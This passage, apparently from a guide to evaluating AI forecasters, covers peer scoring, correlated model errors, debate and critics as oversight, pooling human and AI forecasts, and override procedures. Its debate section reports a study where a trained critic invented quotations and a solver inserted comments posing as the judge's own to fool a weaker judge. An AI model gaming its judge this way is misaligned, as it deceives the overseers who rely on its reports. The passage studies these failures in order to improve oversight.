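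Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 210 pairs of forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They scored each pair on up to 30 questions, using either proxy scores or real outcomes, then checked whether the higher scorer also did better against real outcomes on 30 other questions. After a correction for luck in the second set, proxy scores on 30 questions identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time, compared with about 82% for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than real outcomes, presumably because they are less noisy.

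Surrogate scoring starts from a stand-in that is known to be faulty and corrects for its faults. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, draw a "yes" or "no" from the peers' forecasts and estimate how often that answer is wrong. Let *S*₁ be a forecast's Brier penalty if the event happens and *S*₀ its penalty if it doesn't. If the stand-in is wrong with probability *e* in either direction, the surrogate penalty is

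[(1 − *e*)*S*₀ − *e* *S*₁] / (1 − 2*e*) when the stand-in is "no",

and the same with *S*₀ and *S*₁ exchanged when it is "yes".

If the forecast is 10% and the stand-in has a 20% error rate, the penalties are −0.257 for "no" and 1.077 for "yes", both outside the Brier score's range of 0 to 1. But if the event doesn't happen, the stand-in is "no" 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, exactly what the real outcome would have given. If the event does happen, the average is 0.81, which also matches the penalty from the real outcome.

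The scores depend on the error rate, which Liu and colleagues estimate from how often forecasters agree across many questions. This requires that the questions be independent and similar in kind, and that the forecasters' information be independent given the true outcome. When forecasters share a mistake, they agree more often, so the estimated error rate is too low.

Peer scores have worked well on people. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five such methods to pick out the best forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts before any outcomes were known, then averaged only those forecasters' answers. The mean Brier score, on the scale used here, was between 0.110 and 0.115 depending on the method, compared with 0.145 for averaging everyone's answers. But in one set, where the majority was right only 62% of the time, all five methods did worse than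 the plain average and worse than answering 50% to every question.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is designed to reward people who are right when the majority is not. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel says that infections will halve, when the panel expected 10% to say so. Each of those answers scores ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.1, and each answer from the other 70% scores ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. The idea is that people with real evidence for a view expect more people to share it than outsiders do, so a surprisingly common answer probably has evidence behind it.

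*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind. The truth serum needs a large panel choosing between fixed answers, so a forecast of 7% would have to be entered as a range such as "between 5 and 10%". Most studies of it only told participants that honesty was in their interest, which made answers more truthful whether or not the scoring worked. In the one reviewed study that aimed at long-term forecasting, participants did worse than random guessing. Lehmann concluded that the evidence for these methods was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

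### The reciprocal-scoring experiments

In reciprocal scoring, two groups of good forecasters each try to predict the other group's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can resolve and tested it in two experiments.

The first had 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about COVID cases, the weather, stock prices and other quantities on June 30. The researchers randomly split them into three conditions. One group could win $100 for being close to the outcomes, another for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. These are the median errors, on a standardized scale where lower is better:

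| Condition | Best-guess forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Participants gave equally good best guesses whether they were predicting the superforecasters or the outcomes. Predicting the superforecasters was slightly worse on the second measure, which also included each person's high and low estimates (p = 0.03). Lehmann points out that the participants were not predicting a group like themselves. They probably thought the superforecasters were better forecasters than they were, so giving an honest best guess was an obvious strategy. The experiment also measured how hard people try for a prize, which is not the main worry with an AI forecaster.

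The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID under various policies, such as a mask mandate. Their payment depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Asked afterward, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

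However, the forecasters were far too optimistic about the total. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have earned less than colleagues who expected 280,000. The policy rankings may still have been good, since a shared error in the total need not change the order, but agreement between teams doesn't show that they were.

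Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using unusual information. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language loses money by using it if the other team has missed it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But 50 runs of one AI system with the same search tool aren't independent, so all 50 could easily miss it.

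### When the peers are AI models

Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%. Five AI forecasters built on similar models give it 5 to 9%, and a sixth gives it 20%. Each forecaster's penalty is its squared distance from the median of the other five. The last column shows the avoidable part of its expected Brier score, which is its squared distance from the true 20%.

| Forecast | Median of the others | Peer penalty | Avoidable Brier penalty |
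|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.0009 | 0.0225 |
| 6% | 8% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 7% | 8% | 0.0001 | 0.0169 |
| 8% | 7% | 0.0001 | 0.0144 |
| 9% | 7% | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.0169 | 0 |

The only accurate forecaster gets by far the worst peer score. If forecasters share a bias *b* and each adds private noise with variance *s*², the squared distance between any two of them averages 2*s*². The bias cancels, so the peer score measures only how noisy they are.

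Averaging the five biased forecasters doesn't help much either. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. For these five, that is 0.0171 − 0.0002 = 0.0169.

The main question is therefore how similar real models' errors are, and several recent studies have measured this. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search. All three leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This correlation overstates the problem because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error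 in the same direction, even if their reasoning was independent.

Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models averaged 0.175. If nobody could have foreseen what the crowd missed, the correlation between the models' remaining errors is a little over 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces noise only as much as averaging 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones.

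The models in Spiro's study are old, but newer ones also resemble one another. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close together, while those from Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. The best team of five forecasts used the specialized model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but replacing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. The sample is small, and some of the similarity may come from the evidence, which the researchers had collected in advance, or from accuracy, since accurate forecasters should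 agree to some extent.

Tests with fixed answers give clearer evidence because models that miss a question can choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

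Buying models from different companies does not reliably provide independent peers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

COVID forecasting models have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models from the main US collection of COVID forecasts and found that they fell into a few families, often with correlations above 0.95 within a family. Combining 28 unbiased models with independent errors would have improved accuracy by 97%. The actual improvement was 34%, about what an average error correlation of 0.65 would produce.

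Before relying on peer scores, an overseer can test them on several hundred questions that have already resolved. Peer scores and Brier scores should rank the panel's members in roughly the same order. If they don't, the overseer has no good reason to trust peer scores on questions about 2040. Matching rankings are weaker evidence for peer scores than mismatched rankings are against them, because the models may share a bias about distant technology that doesn't appear in questions about next month.

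The panel should include people, and its AI members should work from different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving forecasters separate sets of evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions. It recommends that evaluators report both how much the models overlap and how much their evidence overlaps. A vendor that advertises agreement among several AI systems should be able to supply both figures.

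### A schedule for the colds question

Here is one way to follow the 7% forecast from January 2027:

| When | What to score or record | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Brier scores on 200 new questions about vaccines, air cleaning and disease counts | The forecaster trails a second system by 0.01 or more over a year |
| Every quarter | The average of three new runs of the 2040 question | A shift of 4.5 points or more with no news to explain it |
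| When an indicator resolves | The new 2040 forecast and the one promised for that result | A gap of 4.5 points or more |
| Every year | Forecasts from a panel of people and AI systems | The human median is less than half or more than twice the forecast |
| 2031 to 2033 | Whether the first products arrive | A product before 2031, or none by the end of 2033 |

Asking 200 questions a quarter gives 800 a year, just above the 784 needed to detect a lead of 0.01 if the questions are independent. At $8 each, they would cost $6,400 a year for each system. A small donor could ask 25 a quarter instead, but would need almost eight years to detect the same lead.

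Three runs are enough to test the promise about the spray trial, where a success should raise the forecast by 18 points, but not the promise about the national count, where the expected rise is only 1.5 points. Detecting a shift that small takes about 28 runs before and 28 after, which would cost $448 in all. Few donors would act differently at 8.5% than at 7%.

If the spray trial fails, nobody will be able to score the 25% forecast, which was conditional on the trial succeeding. Even the final outcome may provide little evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster gave a 7% chance that infections would halve by 2040, and another gave 14%. If infections have not halved by then, the odds that the first was the better forecaster rise by about 8% (0.93/0.86). If they have halved, the odds that the second was better double.

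## Using critics and debate to examine a forecast

Someone who could not have produced a forecast may still be able to settle an argument about it. A donor can't estimate the chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040 as well as a good AI forecaster can, but the donor can check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Much of scalable oversight relies on people being able to check work they couldn't produce. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

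### Three procedures

The simplest procedure uses one critic:

1. The user saves the forecast, the rationale and the sources.
2. A different model reads them and decides whether it agrees with the number. If it disagrees, it names the most serious flaw in at most 150 words, quotes the passage that shows it, and states which way the forecast should move.
3. The judge, who may be the user, checks the passage and decides whether the objection holds before seeing any revised number.
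4. The forecaster runs the question again with the flaw corrected.

To give the debaters opposing positions, the user picks the probability at which the decision would change. If the donor would fund the project only at a 10% chance or better, one debater argues that the chance is higher and the other that it is lower.

1. Each judge writes down a probability.
2. Both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time and then reply to each other twice, with a limit of 100 words per turn.
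3. Half the judges read the debate with the speakers in the opposite order.
4. The judges vote separately, state their confidence, and write down a new probability.

One model can also write both sides. In one prompt, Reber and colleagues asked the model to make the strongest case for a high probability, then attack every argument it had just made.

The third procedure splits the question into parts. Different people or models estimate each part without seeing the other answers, and a formula combines them. In the invented consistency checks on the colds question, the direct forecast was 7%, but a 50% chance of a product and a 24% chance of success with one implied at least 12%. Splitting the 24% can show where the conflict comes from:

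| | Product on sale | Most people use it | Infections then halve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions behind the 12% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Separate estimates | 50% | 20% | 70% | 7% |

The whole gap comes from how many people would use the product, which is much easier to research than the original question. But the formula leaves out every other way infections could halve, and the separate estimates may also be wrong.

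The procedures are good at checking different things:

| Part of the forecast | One critic | Two-sided debate | Splitting the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited facts | Yes, if the judge opens the source | Yes, if the judge opens the source | Only those behind a disputed part |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes, by recalculating |
| Choice of base rate | Can challenge it | Can compare two candidates | Can replace it with narrower ones |
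| Missed scenarios | If the critic thinks of one | Each side looks for those that help it | Only if someone adds a branch |
| Weight of many small clues | No | No | No |

The last row is a serious gap. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2% and finds thirty independent clues that each raise the odds by 5%. Its forecast should be about 8%. If each clue should raise the odds by only 2%, the forecast should be under 4%. A judge could examine any of the clues and find nothing wrong, because nobody can argue convincingly about whether one news article should raise the odds by 5% or 2%. Only a record of scored forecasts can show whether a forecaster gets such weights right.

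### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, a study led by Zachary Kenton found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent benefit over having the judge answer directly.

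The newer experiments help explain when a critic is useful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. In one condition, the judge heard only the solver's defense. In the other, it also heard a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge recognizes right and wrong answers.)

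In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single critique is usually the better choice. These conditions are a plausible rule, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

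Debate can also make people's judgments more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, selecting participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), which also grouped judges by their prior beliefs, found smaller gains among people who started out more accurate.

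The 57.6% accuracy is less impressive than the gain. Based on the percentages, 92 people appear to have judged these debates, which is too few to distinguish 57.6% from chance. Combining judges' votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled separate votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy.

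AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *SLMJury* (2026) similarly found that no group of small models judged answers better by debating than its strongest member did alone. A user who wants a cheap model to judge disputes should test it first.

All these experiments had known answers, so researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Nobody can yet check a 7% forecast for 2040 that way. The forecast's evidence is the part most like the successful experiments, because the forecaster has read 212 sources that the judge hasn't. The results therefore support using critics to check those sources more than to choose a probability.

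The user can test debate directly on short-term questions. Judges give a probability before and after each debate, and the user compares both probabilities with the outcome and with the forecaster's original number. The comparison with the forecaster is essential because a debate could improve the judges' forecasts and still leave them worse than the forecaster's. Detecting a difference of 0.01 Brier points would again take about 784 questions.

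### Judges who reward persuasion

The main objection to debate is that judges may side with the better speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or rely on first impressions. Among 369 judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. This figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

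Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, so two of the stories may have been harder. Of the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This is a good reason to have judges open the sources before they vote, though it doesn't prove that looking at evidence made them more accurate.

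Training can make the problem worse, because a critic rewarded for winning learns whatever tactics win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without length limits, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Even with limits, it learned to invent quotations when the judge was especially weak. Telling it to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it earned more reward by attacking them.

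The same study also provides some of the best evidence for debate. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts.

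Persuasion does distort verdicts, but one-sided persuasion seems worse. A user who reads only the forecaster's rationale is like Carro and colleagues' comparison group, which heard one adviser and gained nothing. Still, the case for debate is weaker for forecasts than for mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer.

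### What argument does to forecasts

Forecasters can also argue with one another before giving their final numbers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Three models made separate forecasts, read one another's numbers and reasons, and then forecast again. The study scored the median forecast from each round by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

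| Group | Evidence | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| The same three models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is like assigning the actual outcome a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6%. It would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four tests. Exchanging reasons may therefore help different models a little, but there is no sign that it helps copies of one model. He and colleagues also found, using the Martingale Score, that beliefs tended to become entrenched when a model debated a copy of itself. The supervisor in the Bridgewater system has an advantage over these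 groups because it can search for new evidence when its agents disagree.

People can argue for much longer without agreeing. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

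The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that movement was not all due to argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

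Much of the dispute was over which base rate to use. Skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from how often more intelligent species have driven others extinct. Eight weeks of debate exposed this difference but did not resolve it. The debate also revealed some agreement. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

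*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. A user who stages a debate over a long-range forecast should expect a clearer account of the disagreement rather than a consensus.

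### A critic attacks the colds forecast

Suppose a critic objects that the first reason for the 7%, fifty years of failed vaccine work, is weak evidence about the project's nasal sprays and air cleaning. The judge checks the project's plan and finds that it includes both.

The judge then asks for the forecast with and without the disputed step. Three runs use the original question, and three add an instruction to count the vaccine history only as evidence about vaccines. Unlike an ablation, this leaves all the articles in place and changes only what the forecaster may infer from them. With the same run-to-run noise as in the ablation example, a shift has to reach 4.5 points to be significant. Here are three possible results:

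| Forecast without the step | Shift | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Large | The forecast depended on the step | Find a base rate for sprays and air cleaning |
| 9% | Small | A weak effect or noise | Ignore it, unless 9% would change the decision |
| 7% | None | The step did not matter, other reasons were enough, or the forecaster ignored the instruction | Remove a second reason as well and rerun |

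A large shift shows that the step mattered, but the forecaster may now have no base rate, and 14% could be worse than its old number. The forecaster may also change its number after any criticism. To test for that, the judge can make three more runs with an objection that shouldn't matter, such as a complaint that the count of 200 cold viruses, which is still correct, comes from an old textbook. If the forecast rises to 14% again, the judge has learned nothing about vaccines. At $8 a run, all nine runs cost $72.

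If the forecast doesn't move, the critic may still be right about vaccines. The user should then correct the rationale and keep the number.

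## Deciding how much weight the number gets and when to override it

A forecast can pass every check and still leave the user unsure how much to rely on it. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a key supplier will go bankrupt within a year. An AI forecaster gives this a 7% chance, and a panel of the manufacturer's own experts gives it 25%. The company can follow one number or combine the two, and a manager who thinks the result is wrong may want to override it.

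### Whether a good record is enough

Some people think a good record is reason enough to trust a forecaster. Most people who rely on weather forecasts have never looked inside a weather model. They trust the forecasts because it rains about as often as the forecasts say it will. The psychologist Paul Meehl made a similar case in 1954. He compared clinicians' predictions, such as how patients would respond to treatment, with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. In a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons, the human experts clearly won only eight, even though only they could explain their predictions. On this view, demanding reasons encourages people to replace an accurate forecast with a less accurate one that has a more convincing explanation.

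The opposing view is that a number alone is too little to work with. A user who sees the reasons can notice that the forecaster misread the question. Reasons also affect what to do. The manufacturer could pay its invoices early if the supplier is short of cash, but extra stock would help more if the supplier's workers are about to strike, and a 7% forecast is consistent with either cause. A manager who has to defend the decision to a board also needs something the board can examine. An explicit model is best for this, because a skeptic can change one assumption and see how the result changes.

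Harford adds that the process of forecasting is often valuable. He compares leaving it to an AI with having a language model write an essay, where the person who typed the prompt misses out on the thinking. A good planning exercise makes experts and decision makers work through the possibilities together. He also cites Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization.

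The comparison with weather models and Meehl's formulas is weaker than it looks, because an AI forecaster answers questions that vary widely and its vendor can replace the model overnight. A weather model forecasts the same kinds of events every day, and Meehl's formulas used the same inputs each time and were short enough to print.

On the other hand, most uses of reasons don't require faithful ones. To choose between early payment and extra stock, the manufacturer needs true facts about the supplier, whether or not those facts produced the 7%. The board needs the same facts. Faithfulness matters mainly for predicting when the forecaster will fail, for example because it relied on a source that won't exist for the next question. Staff can also get the benefits of working through a question themselves and still use the AI forecaster's number.

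The choice between the two views therefore depends on the circumstances:

| | The record may be enough | Reasons are needed too |
|---|---|---|
| Similar forecasts that have resolved | Hundreds | Few or none |
| Feedback | Within months | Years away |
| Action | The same whatever the cause | Depends on the cause |
| Private information | The user has none | The user knows something the forecaster doesn't |
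| Who bears the cost of a mistake | The user | Other people, who can demand an explanation |

If the vendor has scored hundreds of one-year bankruptcy forecasts, the supplier question belongs mostly in the first column. The forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040 belongs mostly in the second.

### Pooling the two forecasts

The company doesn't have to choose between its experts and the AI forecaster. A common way to combine forecasts uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 7% chance means odds of 0.075, and 25% means odds of 0.333. Log-odds pooling takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, with a weight *w* on the AI forecaster:

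ln(pooled odds) = *w* × ln(AI odds) + (1 − *w*) × ln(panel odds).

With a weight of 0.7, this is 0.7 × (−2.59) + 0.3 × (−1.10) = −2.14. That gives odds of 0.118, or a probability of about 10.5%. The alternative is a plain weighted average of the probabilities:

| Weight on the AI forecaster | Log-odds pool | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13.7% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 10.5% | 12.4% |
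| 0.8 | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |

The two methods differ most near 0 and 100%. A move from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much in log-odds pooling as one from 50% to 9%, but barely changes a plain average.

The company fits the weight on resolved questions that both the panel and the AI forecaster answered. It tries weights from 0 to 1 in small steps, keeps the one with the best Brier score, and checks it on questions it didn't use for fitting. The panel must write down its forecasts before seeing the AI forecaster's, and without asking a chatbot. Spiro describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. If each panelist has already moved halfway toward the AI forecast in log-odds, a weight of 0.7 on that forecast gives the AI an effective weight of 0.85.

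Peng, Luo and colleagues tested fitted weights on ForecastBench questions in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026). They formed 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters, each pair weaker than a third forecaster that had answered the same questions, and checked whether the pair's combined forecast could match the third forecaster's. With plain pooling, 28% of pairs succeeded using fitted weights and 6% using equal weights. With log-odds pooling, the figures were 7.5% and 4.6%, respectively.

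Fitting the weights helped, but log-odds pooling was the weaker method, so it is worth trying both. In this study, which included no human forecasters, the fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, which let them correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. The random split could put parts of the same question in both the fitting set and the test set, which would make the fitted weights look more accurate than they are.

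Equal weights are a sensible start when there is little data. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) notes that they have performed well in surveys of professional economic forecasters. But averaging a good forecast equally with a much worse one can make it less accurate. Suppose the AI forecaster's avoidable squared error averages *a* and the panel's averages *b*. If their errors are unrelated, equal weights beat the AI forecaster alone only if *b* is less than 3*a*, by the same arithmetic used earlier for averaging a forecast with a market price. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, *b* has to be less than about 1.7*a*, and once *b* reaches 4*a* the panel should get no weight.

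*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies the same problem for someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. If human and AI errors tend to go in opposite directions and the AI is at least somewhat informative, the person can always find a small weight for the AI that improves the forecast. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, improvement is guaranteed only when the AI is informative enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh their shared errors.

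The condition Byun and Wilder derive is more useful than their estimate of how closely human errors correlate with GPT-5's. On ForecastBench questions, they found a correlation of 0.96, and their cautious combination did no better than recalibrated human forecasts. The correlation is inflated because they measured both errors against the same outcome, as in Spiro's study. The raw squared errors they report, 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, are also far worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time, and don't resemble other ForecastBench results.

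Other tests of combining people and AI have had mixed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of only people or only models. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, but it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Blends that include market prices need to be tested separately. In *ForecastGym* (2026), even a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight did slightly worse than the market alone.

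It also seems better to combine the human and AI forecasts with a formula than to ask the AI forecaster to take the human view into account. In a 2024 study led by Philipp Schoenegger, models given the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17 to 28%, but averaging the human and model forecasts was more accurate.

### From a probability to an action

A backup contract would cost the manufacturer $1 million and prevent a $10 million loss if the supplier went bankrupt. The contract is worth buying if the chance of bankruptcy times $10 million is more than $1 million, so the threshold is 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If the contract covered only half the loss, the threshold would be 20%.

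The company should buy the contract at a weight of 0.7, where the log-odds pool is 10.5%, but not at 0.8, where it is 9.2%. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.74. Nobody can fit a weight that precisely, since on questions with forecasts like these it would take about 17,000 outcomes to show that 0.7 was better than 0.8. The company should work out the action for a range of weights, such as 0.5 to 0.9, and treat the decision as settled only if the action is the same across the range.

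Here it doesn't, so the company should consider what each mistake would cost. If the true chance is 10.5%, going without the contract costs only $50,000 more on average than buying it. But one of the two forecasts could be right and the other badly wrong. If the panel's 25% is right, going without costs an average of $1.5 million more. If the AI forecaster's 7% is right, buying wastes an average of $300,000. The company should therefore buy if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the panel is right. This is the same as using the plain average, which suits cases where one forecaster is right and the user can't tell which. Log-odds pooling makes more sense when each forecaster has part of the evidence.

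If the question lies outside the forecaster's record, the user has no suitable outcomes for fitting a weight and has only a range. Sometimes a range is enough. The human superforecaster gave the colds question 5 to 10%, so a donor with a 20% threshold would decline whatever the weight.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. A bakery that loses more by running out of bread than by having some left over should bake more than the forecast suggests. The manager should adjust the amount baked and leave the forecast unchanged. People who raise a probability "to be safe" hide their reason for acting and make the record of forecasts unreliable.

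### Broken legs

Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with the 90%, because the formula has no way to use this fact, which is well established and almost settles the question.

Real cases are seldom that clear. Meehl and his colleagues later warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. Calculating the odds shows how far a new fact should move the forecast. Suppose the manufacturer learns privately that the supplier's main bank has refused to renew its loan. If such refusals are ten times as common among suppliers that go bankrupt as among those that survive, the odds of bankruptcy rise from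 0.075 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 7% to 43%. If they are only twice as common, the probability rises to 13%. A manager who jumps to 50% in the second case is right that the refusal matters but badly overestimates how much.

A user can give an AI forecaster facts that Meehl's formula could not take into account, such as the broken leg in his example. When such a fact comes up, the user can often add it and rerun the forecast instead of overriding it. But the forecaster may treat whatever it reads as true, as the small one that Sarfati and colleagues tested with planted articles usually did. So if the forecast changes after a manager adds a rumor, the change doesn't confirm the rumor.

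### A procedure for overrides

1. Before seeing the AI forecast, the manager writes down a probability.
2. If the manager then disagrees with the AI forecast, they write down the fact behind the disagreement, its source, and how far it should move the forecast. "It feels too low" isn't a fact.
3. Someone else checks the fact and looks for it in the forecaster's sources. If the forecaster already used it, adding it again could count it twice.
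4. The manager runs the question three times without the fact and three times with it. As a control, three more runs add a true but irrelevant fact of similar length.
5. If the forecast moves by a sensible amount, the company uses the new number and no override is necessary.
6. If it hardly moves, the manager reads the new rationale. A rationale that gives a checkable reason for discounting the fact hasn't ignored it, and the forecast stands unless that reason is wrong. If the fact is missing or misread, the manager states it more plainly and reruns the question.
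7. If the forecaster still ignores the fact, the manager may override and records both numbers.

Given the run-to-run noise in the earlier ablation example, a change in the forecast is significant only if it is at least 4.5 points. If the company can't enter the fact into the system because it is confidential, the manager can estimate its effect on the odds, as with the bank loan, and log that calculation instead.

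Here is an invented log of four overrides:

| Event | AI forecast | With the fact added | Override | Happened? | Brier, fact added | Brier, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
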